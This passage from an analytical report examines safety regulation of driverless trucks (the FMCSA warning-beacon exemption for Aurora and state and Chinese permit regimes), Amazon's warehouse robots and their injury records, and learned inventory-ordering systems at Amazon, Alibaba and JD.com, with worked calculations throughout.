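Aurora could learn much more from the same 10 hours. Traffic in its roadside study was about 55 vehicles a minute, so if traffic during the waiver was similar, about 33,000 vehicles passed its flashing trucks. The trucks carry sensors that can record when each driver slowed or moved over, and how much room they left. If Aurora also ran some stops with triangles, and some with hazard lights alone on a closed road, it could supply the comparison that both 2022 studies lacked. The waiver's reporting rules didn't require any of this.

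### The drivers' objections and the five-year exemption

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small-business truckers, formally opposed the exemption in May 2026. It argued that the two studies did not cover the range of curves, hills, weather, trailers and breakdowns that the rule has to address. It had pointed out in 2023 that triangles keep working when a truck's electronics fail, as Land Line reported. A second power source protects against one broken circuit but doesn't help if the truck is on fire or on its side.

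The docket held 364 comments, many from truck drivers who opposed the request. Land Line's *Driverless truck fleets could expand with FMCSA exemption* (2026) quotes two drivers. Michael Eaton wrote that the purpose of triangles is "advance warning distance" and that a few seconds can decide whether a crash happens. The arithmetic above supports his point for curves. Chris Hughes asked who would answer for a crash: the carrier, the truck's manufacturer or the software company. The waiver made the carrier responsible for reporting and for following the conditions, but it doesn't settle who pays an injured motorist. That question will matter more as Aurora's customers begin to own and run the trucks themselves.

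Aurora also had some good arguments. Triangles blow over, and a person has to walk along a highway to place them. A driver may take up to ten minutes to set them out, and about 550 vehicles would pass in that time at the traffic levels in Aurora's study. Neither 2022 study measured the effect of this delay, because both compared the devices once they were in place. The Fraternal Order of Police (2026), a police officers' organisation, wrote that beacons make a stopped truck easier for everyone to see, including officers.

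FMCSA granted the exemption from October 7, 2026, to October 7, 2031. Cruz (2026) reported in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* that the beacons must now come on within five minutes, half the time allowed under the waiver. Carriers must report every year and after certain crashes. Other companies with equivalent trucks can again join by notifying the agency and showing they meet the conditions. The agency told OOIDA that, given Aurora's studies and test data and the new requirements, the beacons would be at least as safe as triangles.

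That answer is reasonable for a straight interstate, where the light comes on quickly and is visible from far away, but it is weak for blind curves. The new conditions control how the beacon is built and when it flashes, but they don't put a warning 500 feet back up the road. FMCSA could have required trucks to avoid stopping just past a curve or crest whenever they can still choose where to stop. Aurora already picks its pull-over spots in advance, so it could probably have met such a condition on most trips.

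FMCSA also emphasised that nobody would have to leave the cab to place triangles in traffic. In 2024 it had set that benefit aside because the applicants wanted the exemption for trucks with no driver to protect. The benefit is real if someone would otherwise be sent out to the truck, or if an observer is riding along. But it would be far larger for ordinary trucks, which the exemption excludes, although Aurora had suggested including them. If beacons are as safe as triangles, it is odd to still require human drivers to walk onto the shoulder to place triangles.

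The Transportation Trades Department, a group of unions, argued during the first application that the companies should have asked FMCSA to change the rule. An exemption that any qualified carrier can join for five years is close to a rule change, but FMCSA only had to assess one company's trucks and evidence to grant it.

### What federal rules leave out

The triangle dispute got so much attention partly because federal law contains little else specific to trucks with no driver. Two agencies regulate truck safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for new vehicles, including their brakes and lights. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a defect. The standards include no test of whether software can drive. NHTSA also collects the crash reports that companies such as Aurora must file.

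FMCSA regulates the carriers that run the trucks. Carriers must inspect and maintain their vehicles whether or not anyone is aboard. Rules about driving hours, drug tests and commercial licences were written for human drivers, and in 2018 the Department of Transportation announced that these rules do not apply to a truck that needs no human operator.

No US federal body approves a driving system before a company uses it, whereas European regulators require approval first. FMCSA examined 64 minutes of beacon tests, published its criticisms and made the evidence public. Aurora never needed an exemption for the software that steers an 80,000-pound truck at 65 miles an hour, so no agency has to review that software in the same way.

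The U.S. Department of Transportation's Automated Vehicles National Strategy of September 3, 2026, includes plans for driverless-truck regulations, freight corridors that cross state lines and federal safety standards, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). The aim is to move from limited deployments to broader ones, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

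FMCSA has been working on operating rules for years. It first asked for public views in 2019. In 2023 it asked the public again, this time including whether carriers should notify it before running driverless trucks, how to oversee remote assistants and how to inspect the trucks. Rules on those subjects would fill gaps. Under a notification rule, for example, FMCSA would know which carriers run driverless trucks, which it now learns only from carriers that give notice because they want to use beacons. But none of the three rules would require an outsider to check the driving.

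Congress could move faster by passing the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which Representative Vince Fong introduced in July 2025. The bill would let Level 4 trucks cross state lines without a person aboard, override state laws that require one, and write cab-mounted beacons into federal law. For now, states decide whether driverless trucks may use their roads.

### California, Texas and China

California grants companies permission in stages, first to test self-driving vehicles with a trained person at the wheel, then to test without one, and finally to operate commercially. Until 2026 the state barred vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds from this process. It issued the first test permits for heavy trucks that August (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

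A 2025 draft of the rules called for 500,000 test miles by heavy trucks at each stage. Aurora's 34 trucks drove that far in three months. Driving that distance without a crash would rule out a rate above six crashes per million miles, which is useful only for minor collisions. The state's advantage is that it can review the record before the person leaves the cab and refuse to let the truck run without one.

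The Teamsters, a union whose members include many truck drivers, wants to keep a person in the cab. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The union is now trying again with a lawsuit, which Popa reported. It is defending jobs as well as safety, and a rule requiring a person in every cab would protect jobs even if the trucks turned out to be safer without one. Its safety argument still deserves consideration, because a person in the cab can take over when the software fails.

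When Aurora launched its driverless trucks in Texas in May 2025, a 2017 state law let driverless vehicles use public roads without a permit if they were insured, could obey traffic laws and recorded data. A law passed a few weeks later requires commercial operators to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. To get it, a company must declare that its vehicles meet the legal requirements, including that they can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and give emergency services a plan for dealing with them. It doesn't have to complete a set number of test miles. The department can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, so it mostly judges the evidence after the trucks are on the road.

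The federal exemption overrides conflicting state rules on warning triangles for interstate trips. It doesn't exempt trucks from California's permit stages or the Texas authorisation.

China also uses staged permits, which local authorities issue under national rules. Under the 2021 version, an approved testing body must test the vehicle's self-driving functions before it goes on public roads, which neither Texas nor FMCSA requires. The company must then complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres on the roads it plans to use, without a traffic violation or an at-fault crash, before it can carry goods or passengers there on a trial basis. A clean 1,000 kilometres rules out only a rate above about one such crash every 330 kilometres, so most of the assurance has to come from the earlier test and from the limits on where the truck may go. The transport ministry's 2023 guidance said that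 self-driving trucks in commercial service should in principle carry a safety operator, while robotaxis in approved areas could rely on remote ones. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, has been testing a compromise in which a person drives the lead truck of a convoy and the other trucks follow by themselves.

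## Amazon's robotic warehouses and the standards for machinery

Warehouse robots far outnumber driverless trucks, but they work on private property and need no permit. Amazon put its millionth robot to work in July 2025, when about 1.2 million people worked in its warehouses, according to GeekWire. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, loosely estimates that Amazon has well over a million robots, perhaps 1.5 million, but the firmest figure is Amazon's own one million.

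### Who does what

Suppose someone orders a bottle of shampoo stored in a warehouse like Amazon's in Shreveport, Louisiana, which uses eight robotic systems. A worker has already put the bottle into a pod, a tall set of shelves. A flat robot called Hercules slides under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a station, where a worker takes out the bottle. Sometimes an arm called Sparrow picks the item instead. A machine makes a paper bag to fit. An arm called Robin puts the package on another mobile robot, and an arm called Cardinal stacks it in a cart with others. Finally Proteus, a robot that finds its own way around the building, takes the cart to the loading dock.

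Amazon told Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that robots help with roughly 75 per cent of its orders. People still do much of the stowing, picking and packing. They also step in when robots get stuck. During a visit reported by Fortune (2024), a worker steered a stalled robot with a joystick. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that some workers at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, have moved into technical roles, and that a senior manager there would not predict how automation will affect jobs in the long run.

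Amazon's warehouse robots change quickly. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by late February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025). In June 2026 it showed a new version of Proteus that takes conversational instructions, the Tucson Post reported in *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands*. Someone has to reconsider whether the equipment is safe after each change.

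### Fences, distances and forces

That work starts with a risk assessment. Engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone during normal work, cleaning and repair. They rate each hazard by how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Then they design out the hazards they can, guard against the rest, and use warnings and training for whatever risk remains.

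The simplest guard is a fence. Hercules and the stronger Titan run in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. A specialist who goes in, perhaps to pick up a fallen item, needs another safeguard. Fortune (2019) described a belt that makes nearby robots halt and others slow down or reroute. Proteus works among ordinary employees, so it has to detect them itself.

Four sets of standards cover most of this equipment. ISO 10218, last revised in 2025, covers robot arms. Part 1 is for the company that builds the arm, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that installs it for a particular job. An arm that is harmless holding a paper bag could be dangerous holding a knife, and only the integrator knows which it will hold. ANSI/A3 R15.06 is the American edition of the same standard. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and the floor they run on, because a truck that is safe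 in an open aisle can crush someone in a narrow one. The American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, including an arm on a moving base.

When people and a moving arm share a space without a fence, engineers calculate how close a person may come before the arm must slow or stop. The usual assumption is that the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second. Take an arm that moves at 1 metre a second, needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds:

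- the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres
- the arm covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking
- the minimum distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

Engineers add a margin for sensor error and for a hand that reaches ahead of the body. If the arm slows to 0.25 metres a second and can then stop in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.36 metres. Many robots therefore slow down as someone approaches and stop only if the person keeps coming. This automatic halt is called a protective stop, while an emergency stop happens when a person presses the red button.

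If a robot's job involves contact with people, the limits apply to force instead. A 2016 technical specification, whose content is now part of the ISO 10218 series, suggests at most 140 newtons on a trapped hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. An arm needs to sense contact to respect these limits. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, called typical commercial robots "numb and dumb" because they either make an emergency stop or smash through whatever they hit. Amazon's newer Vulcan arm has a sense of touch.

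The electronics behind a stop must also be reliable. ISO 3691-4 generally expects the system that detects people to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That is strict for one machine, but if a million robots each ran 5,000 hours a year and only just met the limit, about 5,000 detection systems would fail dangerously every year. Few of those failures would hurt anyone, because a person would have to be in the way before a check caught the fault, and many robots are behind fences. But the failures are one reason Amazon can't rely on detection alone.

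### OSHA and the European Machinery Regulation

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has no standard specifically for robots and doesn't approve robots before companies use them. It applies general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power before repairs. It can also use the "general duty" clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The ISO and American robot standards are voluntary, but OSHA can cite them to show that a hazard was recognised.

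OSHA also requires employers to record injuries that need more than first aid, and most of what outsiders know about Amazon's warehouses comes from those records. OSHA has no ergonomics rule because Congress repealed one in 2001. In December 2024 Amazon settled a group of federal ergonomics cases by paying $145,000 and agreeing to company-wide measures. The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health and labour policy, wrote to Amazon that OSHA and state regulators had repeatedly cited the company.

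In Europe the maker of a machine must carry out a conformity assessment, usually by itself, and then affix the CE mark. According to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, with no transition period. The date a robot is sold therefore determines which law it must follow.

The Regulation requires an outside assessment for six kinds of equipment, according to a European Parliament summary. Four are familiar hazards, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. A camera system that uses machine learning to decide when a robot must stop for a person would fall into this group. It is less clear how far "self-evolving" covers a model that the maker trains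 once and then freezes. In *The new European Machinery Regulation*, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA) says it expects harmonised standards and national provisions to add detail to the requirements.

A manufacturer can avoid the outside assessment by leaving machine learning out of the safety function. It could use a conventional laser scanner to stop the robot and a learned model to choose its route. This is good engineering, because an inspector can test a scanner by putting a dummy leg in front of it. Aurora similarly puts readable "invariants" around a learned driving style. But no outside body then has to examine the learned model, even if it decides where a thousand robots go.

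### What the injury records show

The distances and forces above concern a machine hitting a person, but most warehouse injuries have other causes. At Amazon, strains and sprains from repetition, lifting and awkward postures account for more than half of recorded injuries. A robot can contribute to these without touching anyone, by bringing work to people faster.

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran looked for such an effect in yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. They separated severe injuries, which caused workers to miss days of work, from non-severe ones, which did not. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) lists broken bones and traumatic falls among the severe injuries. Robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. Both results make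 sense if the robots take over the dangerous lifting while the remaining workers do fewer kinds of task at a faster pace.

The effect of automation on a warehouse's total injuries depends on what share were severe beforehand. If half of 100 injuries were severe, there would be 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries after automation, a total of 119. The total falls only if more than about two-thirds were severe to begin with. A fall in severe injuries might well be worth the extra strains, but a company that reported only one of the two rates would be misleading.

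The results call for caution because Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses got robots, and the robotic ones may differ in age, size or the goods they handle. The records also end before Amazon introduced Sparrow, Cardinal and Proteus, so the study mostly covers robots that carry shelves. Finally, the same sprained wrist counts as severe if a manager sends the worker home but as non-severe if the manager assigns light duties. More use of light duty at robotic sites would therefore produce the same pattern in the data without making anyone safer.

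The light-duty problem also explains part of the public dispute. Reveal, an investigative newsroom, analysed records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50 per cent higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon disputed Reveal's "serious injury" category and said its own generous recovery time inflated the numbers. OnLabor cites a union-backed figure for 2019 of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, including light-duty cases, which was 54 per cent above the rate at other sites. Amazon responded with company data for 2022, in which robotic sites had lower rates of both recorded and lost-time injuries. None of these comparisons adjusts for differences between the buildings, so the Burtch study deserves more weight.

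In December 2024 the Senate HELP Committee, then chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, concluded after an investigation that Amazon put speed ahead of safety, manipulated its injury data to look safer and falsely claimed that workers had no quotas. The committee drew on Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that had linked the pace of work to injuries and recommended changes that executives rejected. Amazon replied that the report relied on outdated material and that a later internal review had found Soteria's method unsound. The committee had access to internal documents that academics lack, but it was building a case against the company. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over Soteria without the study's data.

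The committee found that Amazon had over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers had been nearly twice as likely to be hurt as those at other companies' warehouses. Both findings can be true because the industry average includes Amazon's own large workforce. If Amazon employed half of the industry's workers and they were hurt at twice the rate of everyone else, its rate would be only a third above the average.

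Amazon reports that the rate of recorded injuries in its US warehouses in 2025 was down 16 per cent in a year and 39 per cent over six years. The rate of lost-time injuries was flat over the year but down 79 per cent over six. These figures imply that the share of recorded injuries that led to time off fell by about two-thirds over the six years (0.21 ÷ 0.61 = 0.34). Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have put more injured workers on light duty. Amazon could show which by publishing its light-duty rate.

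*Failure to Deliver*, by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, uses 2024 data that Amazon reported to OSHA. It puts the serious-injury rate at Amazon's warehouses at nearly double the rate at other warehouses, and the total injury rate at 80 per cent above Amazon's target for 2025, which was to halve its injuries. Amazon's 16 per cent improvement in 2025 would still leave the total rate about 50 per cent above the target, if the Center and Amazon count the same warehouses.

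### Three robots at Erith

On July 16, 2021, a fire started at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots ran on top of a grid and picked groceries stored below. Ocado said the fire appeared to have begun when three robots collided (quoted in Retail Systems, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision*). About 800 people left the building, and nobody was hurt. The London Fire Brigade (2021) sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, and needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

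The fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, according to Ocado's statement in Retail Insight Network. But Erith handled up to 150,000 orders a week, and CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reported that Ocado had to cancel thousands. The site was operating again two days later, and the grid filled its first orders the following week (Ocado Group, 2021). In 2019, a fire that followed an electrical fault had destroyed Ocado's Andover warehouse. The sprinklers and evacuation worked at Erith, and their designers deserve some of the credit for the difference.

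Inspecting the robots one at a time could not have found this hazard. A robot might pass every test of whether it stops for a person, but the danger here was that robots on a grid with no people nearby would collide and start a fire above a building full of goods. Preventing collisions depends partly on the traffic software, and limiting the damage depends on the sprinklers and exits, none of which are part of any single robot.

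European machinery law also covers groups of machines. It treats machines that work together as one unit as a single product, so whoever installs them has to assess the whole. The new Regulation also requires people who modify machinery to assess the risk (Baker McKenzie, 2025). This requirement works best for rare, visible changes, such as a new conveyor, and is much harder to apply to traffic software that changes often.

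### Software that runs the building

Amazon's DeepFleet has to predict what warehouse robots will do before it can help direct them. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes four models trained on records of robots' positions, goals and movements. The model that performed best overall uses data on one robot and its 30 nearest neighbours to predict the robot's next action, then uses that prediction to predict the following one. It was trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data.

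Amazon tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that were not in the training data. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds of traffic. The best model's predicted paths were on average about 8.7 metres from the actual ones. Amazon also measured how accurately the models predicted delays from congestion. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20 per cent. The best model's error was 3.4 per cent of the actual delay, so in this example it would predict roughly 19.3 or 20.7 per cent. The weakest model, which treated the floor as an image, had an error of 187 per cent.

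Testing on unseen floors is good practice, and better than much of the evidence in this field. But both measures cover only how accurately the model predicts traffic, not collisions, blocked exits or the effect on the people at the stations. Amazon says that DeepFleet makes robots' travel 10 per cent more efficient, according to GeekWire. It also says that DeepFleet keeps learning from new data, according to Digital Commerce 360, so a test from last year may be weak evidence about the version running now.

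Faster robots can change a person's job without coming any closer to them. Suppose a picker needs 8 seconds to take an item and then waits 2 seconds for the next pod, which makes 360 picks an hour. If better traffic control removes the wait, the picker makes 450. The fences, sensors and force limits are unchanged, and the robots would pass the same inspection, but the picker's shoulder does 25 per cent more work and no longer gets short rests.

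Other software also affects the pace of work, including the buying system that decides how much stock arrives. Amazon's Project Eluna is an AI agent that advises managers on the floor. In August 2026, *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported that an AI system for scheduling staff had caused trouble with managers. A manager can reject a bad schedule, but it is harder to notice pods arriving slightly faster. European law has separate rules for software that assigns work to employees, but these may not cover a traffic planner, which gives its instructions to robots.

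Amazon could measure the effect quite easily, because strains, unlike fatal truck crashes, are common. It could introduce a new version of DeepFleet in 20 randomly chosen warehouses and keep the old one in another 20. With 2,000 workers in each warehouse and 6 recorded injuries per 100 workers a year, each group would have about 1,200 injuries in six months. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 8 per cent between the groups. Warehouses also differ in other ways, so Amazon would need to compare each with its own earlier record, and might need more than 40. It should count minor injuries and light duty as well as lost time, since the Burtch study suggests that the harm would appear in those categories.

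### Quota laws in California and New York

California's AB 701, in force since 2022, directly regulates the pace of warehouse work. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must tell each worker in writing what quotas apply and what can happen to someone who misses them. They can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. A similar New York law took effect in 2023.

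These laws give workers evidence that machine standards don't provide. A picker can use the speed data to show that the expected rate left no time for a break. The laws also let regulators act before anyone is injured. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses, at $100 for each of 59,017 violations. Amazon appealed, saying that it has no fixed quotas.

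Amazon's argument shows the weakness of these laws. A quota is a required speed with a penalty for missing it. The picker in the example above might have no quota and still make 450 picks an hour because the next pod is always waiting. The employer would then have no quota to disclose, even though an update to the traffic software had raised the pace.

New York has gone further with the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, in force since June 2025. Covered employers must have a qualified person evaluate jobs for strain risks such as rapid pace and repeated movements, then reduce those risks. The evaluation covers the work as people do it, whether a supervisor, a written quota or a robot sets the speed. Its value depends on how often it is repeated, because each software release can change a building's pace. According to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon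 Accountable*, union members at one New York warehouse, who say that Amazon ignored state safety laws, have won a state investigation.

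## Amazon's learned system for buying stock

For some of the goods that Amazon's robots carry, a trained model chose the order quantity days or weeks earlier. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon built such a model and tested it against its existing system, which forecasts demand and then uses an order-up-to formula to turn the forecast into an order. The new model takes information about a product and directly outputs the number of units to buy.

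### State, action and reward

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information available when the model decides. In Amazon's system, it includes stock on hand, orders on the way, past orders and sales, visits to the product's web page, the time until the next public holiday, price, cost and brand. The action is the number of units to order that week. Amazon scales the action by recent sales, so that one network can set orders for both a product that sells three units a week and one that sells 30,000.

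The reward is the week's cash flow:

reward = price × units sold − cost × units ordered

Suppose a bottle of shampoo costs $6 and sells for $10. The warehouse has 20 bottles, customers want 28, and the model orders 30 more. The reward for that week is $10 × 20 − $6 × 30 = $20. Ordering nothing would have earned $200 but left the shelf empty. Amazon therefore trains the model to maximise the total reward over many weeks, counting later money slightly less than money now. This discount discourages overstocking, because cash spent on slow-moving goods comes back late.

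### Replaying the past as a simulator

Amazon couldn't let an untrained model learn by trial and error on real orders, so Madeka and colleagues built a simulator from old records. It used each product's recorded weekly demand, price and cost, together with predicted delivery times. The model could place different orders from Amazon's, and the simulator calculated how much stock Amazon would have had and what it would have sold.

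Sales records understate demand when a product runs out, so the simulator uses page visits to estimate the missed sales. If 100 people visited while the shampoo was in stock and 20 bought it, one visitor in five buys. If another 60 visited after it ran out, the simulator applies the same rate, adds 12 sales to the 20 recorded, and sets that week's demand at 32.

The method assumes that Amazon's orders don't affect demand, prices, costs or delivery times. Madeka and colleagues state this assumption openly and defend it for prices by pointing out that Amazon matches its competitors' prices. If the assumption holds, researchers can use one historical record to score any buying policy. A computer can also work backwards through the stock arithmetic to find how each order affected total profit and adjust the network accordingly, which is much quicker than trying random changes.

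Madeka and colleagues also prove that the simulator's estimate of average profit becomes more accurate as the number of products grows. The proof's weak point is that it treats products as independent samples, although a recession or a port closure affects many products at once. If the results of any two products had a correlation of just 0.01, 80,000 products would give about as accurate an estimate of the average as 100 independent ones (80,000 ÷ (1 + 79,999 × 0.01)). Adding more products from the same two years wouldn't make the estimate much more accurate.

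### The backtests and the live trials

Madeka and colleagues backtested the model on 80,000 products. They trained it on 104 weeks of data from April 2017 and tested it on the next 19 weeks, which ended in August 2019 and so included no Christmas. They scored each policy's profit as a percentage of what a buyer who knew the future would have made. When every policy started with the stock that the order-up-to rule would have left, that rule scored 65.5 and the learned model scored 79.3, or 21 per cent more. A simple adjustment to the rule for typical delivery times raised its score to 74.3, which the learned model beat by only 7 per cent.

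Amazon then ran a 26-week live trial on 10,000 products, randomly choosing which ones the learned model would buy. Stock of those products was 12 per cent lower than stock of the others, plus or minus 6 percentage points, and the difference in revenue was too small to distinguish from zero.

Less stock for the same revenue is a good result, but Madeka and colleagues give no margin of error for revenue. Suppose the products sell $100 million a year, Amazon holds $15 million of stock at a yearly cost of 20 per cent of its value, and Amazon keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales. Cutting stock by 12 per cent would save $360,000 a year, and a 1.8 per cent fall in revenue would cancel that saving. If the margin of error for revenue was also 6 points, the trial could easily have missed a fall of that size.

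*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) reports the first trial again and adds two more, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. By then Amazon had rebuilt the simulator so that an order could arrive in several shipments, or only in part. "Reward" in these results is close to profit.

| Change against the existing system | Trial 1, first simulator | Trial 2, new simulator | Trial 3, new simulator |
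|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | not significant |
| Sales | not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward | not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |

In the first column, the model ordered 31 per cent more units, yet stock fell and sales hardly moved. Suppliers probably never delivered many of the extra units, although the 2022 backtest had assumed they would deliver every order in full. Madeka and colleagues had warned in a footnote that such gaps between simulator and reality could make a backtested improvement meaningless, and advised constantly checking the simulator against reality.

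Trials 2 and 3 are the best evidence that learned buying pays, but the gain was much smaller than in the simulated backtest, where the new model earned 18 per cent more than an order-up-to rule. Part of the reason may be that the production system it was compared with in the live trials was better than that rule. A company that had only a backtest could easily expect a gain five times too large.

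Andaz and colleagues also found that the new simulator predicted deliveries as well for products that the learned model bought as for the others, within the margin of error. This matters because a model trained only on records of old decisions may fail to predict the results of different ones, as *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) explains in a study of how stock leaves warehouses. But the check covered only thousands of products in ordinary months. A supplier that would hardly notice a new buying rule for a few of its products might well notice one applied to all of them.

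### When deliveries take six weeks

Suppose a retailer sells 100 bottles a week, orders every Monday and receives each order two weeks later. A model trained in these conditions might learn to act like an order-up-to rule with a target of 350 bottles. That covers 300 for the two-week wait and the week until the next delivery, plus 50 spare. Then a shortage begins, and every order placed from week 1 onward takes six weeks to arrive.

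| Week | Delivered | On the shelf | Ordered | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The shelf is empty in weeks 5 and 6, but the model orders nothing because the 350 bottles already on the way meet its target. The shelf is empty again from week 11. As long as deliveries take six weeks, the retailer sells 350 bottles every seven weeks to customers who want 700.

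No order placed after the shortage began could have filled the shelf before week 7. A target of 750 from week 1 would have prevented the second gap. A real network might react to some of the signs, but it has never been given data on a six-week delivery, so nobody can predict what it would do.

The simulator's assumption does more damage when the orders cause the shortage. Suppose ten such retailers buy from one factory, which makes 1,000 bottles a week and has no spare capacity. A rumour spreads that deliveries will slow to six weeks. Each retailer sensibly raises its target by 400, so the factory receives orders for 4,000 extra bottles on one Monday. Clearing them takes four weeks, which raises the wait from two weeks to six even though customer demand hasn't changed.

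A replay can't reproduce this. If a policy orders 400 extra bottles in a replay of the calm year, they arrive in two weeks, because the replay uses the recorded two-week delivery time for every order. In a replay of the shortage, a policy that places the extra order one week before the shortage began will appear to do very well. But if ten retailers had actually used that policy, their orders would have started the queue a week earlier.

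Andaz and colleagues fixed part of the problem with a delivery model that accounts for order size. For some products, it predicts that suppliers will fill a smaller share of larger orders. But they still assume that the retailer's orders don't affect the supplier's capacity, which is reasonable for a corner shop but much less so for Amazon. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Amazon and eight other companies to explain how they had handled the pandemic's shortages. Its 2024 report found that some large buyers had threatened suppliers with fines for missed deliveries, and that some suppliers had favoured those buyers.

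Amazon's published backtests also leave out the period that would have tested the assumption hardest. The data used by Andaz and colleagues end on February 1, 2020. In *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records from June 2017 to February 2020 and tested it on May 2022 to May 2023, leaving out the worst of the pandemic. They were studying limited storage space, and because Amazon has only one past record of its own capacity, they tested the policies on 100 simulated capacity histories. The learned model earned about 2 per cent more than the order-up-to rule and broke the storage limits less often. The same approach could be used to simulate shortages in which delivery times lengthen when orders rise.

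Later work from Amazon moves in that direction. *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness* (Liu, Liu and Eisenach, 2025) studies models that choose between sources with different delivery times. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) builds known properties of good ordering rules into the network, which should make its behaviour on unfamiliar data less erratic.

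### Alibaba's full rollout

Alibaba has gone further than a trial, and by October 2025 it was using a single learned policy to decide orders for everything it sells itself on Tmall, its online shopping site. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) puts this at more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. A rollout of this size is unusual, since *AI in Inventory Management*, a review chapter, calls the practical results of such methods mixed so far.

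Alibaba made the model simpler to train by putting the order-up-to rule inside it. The network sets the weights in a sum of recent sales, long-term sales, two forecasts and a constant. That sum is the target, and the usual formula turns it into an order. Without this structure, the same training method left products out of stock on about 10 more days in every 100 in Alibaba's tests on past data. The structure also lets an inspector spot errors in the target, such as 5,000 units for a product that sells ten a week.

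In the 2024 pilot, goods in the test group spent 9.5 fewer days in stock, but Alibaba had picked those products because they were doing badly, and such products tend to improve anyway. After the main rollout in April 2025, time in stock was about one day shorter than under the old system for imported goods and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no visible change in how often products ran out. Alibaba values the reduction at 350 million yuan out of 5 billion yuan of stock, which saves about 13 million yuan a year in financing. These figures come from comparing real results with a simulation of the old system, so they rely on the same kind of assumption as Amazon's backtests.

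Xie and colleagues trained the policy as if each product's delivery time were fixed, and warn that it may hold too little stock if real times vary a lot. They judge the risk worth taking because the simpler model trains better, and the April results support that judgment under normal conditions. Alibaba aims to retrain about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. In the six-week example above, the shelf could already be empty before the first retraining, and about half of the data used for it would still describe the calm period. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) notes that many data-driven methods perform worse when their data quickly go out of date.

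### JD.com's language-model planner

JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, has tested both kinds of learned planner. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* reports a field experiment there in which a neural network that chose order quantities cut the costs of holding stock and of running out. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on a language model, which works more like an analyst.

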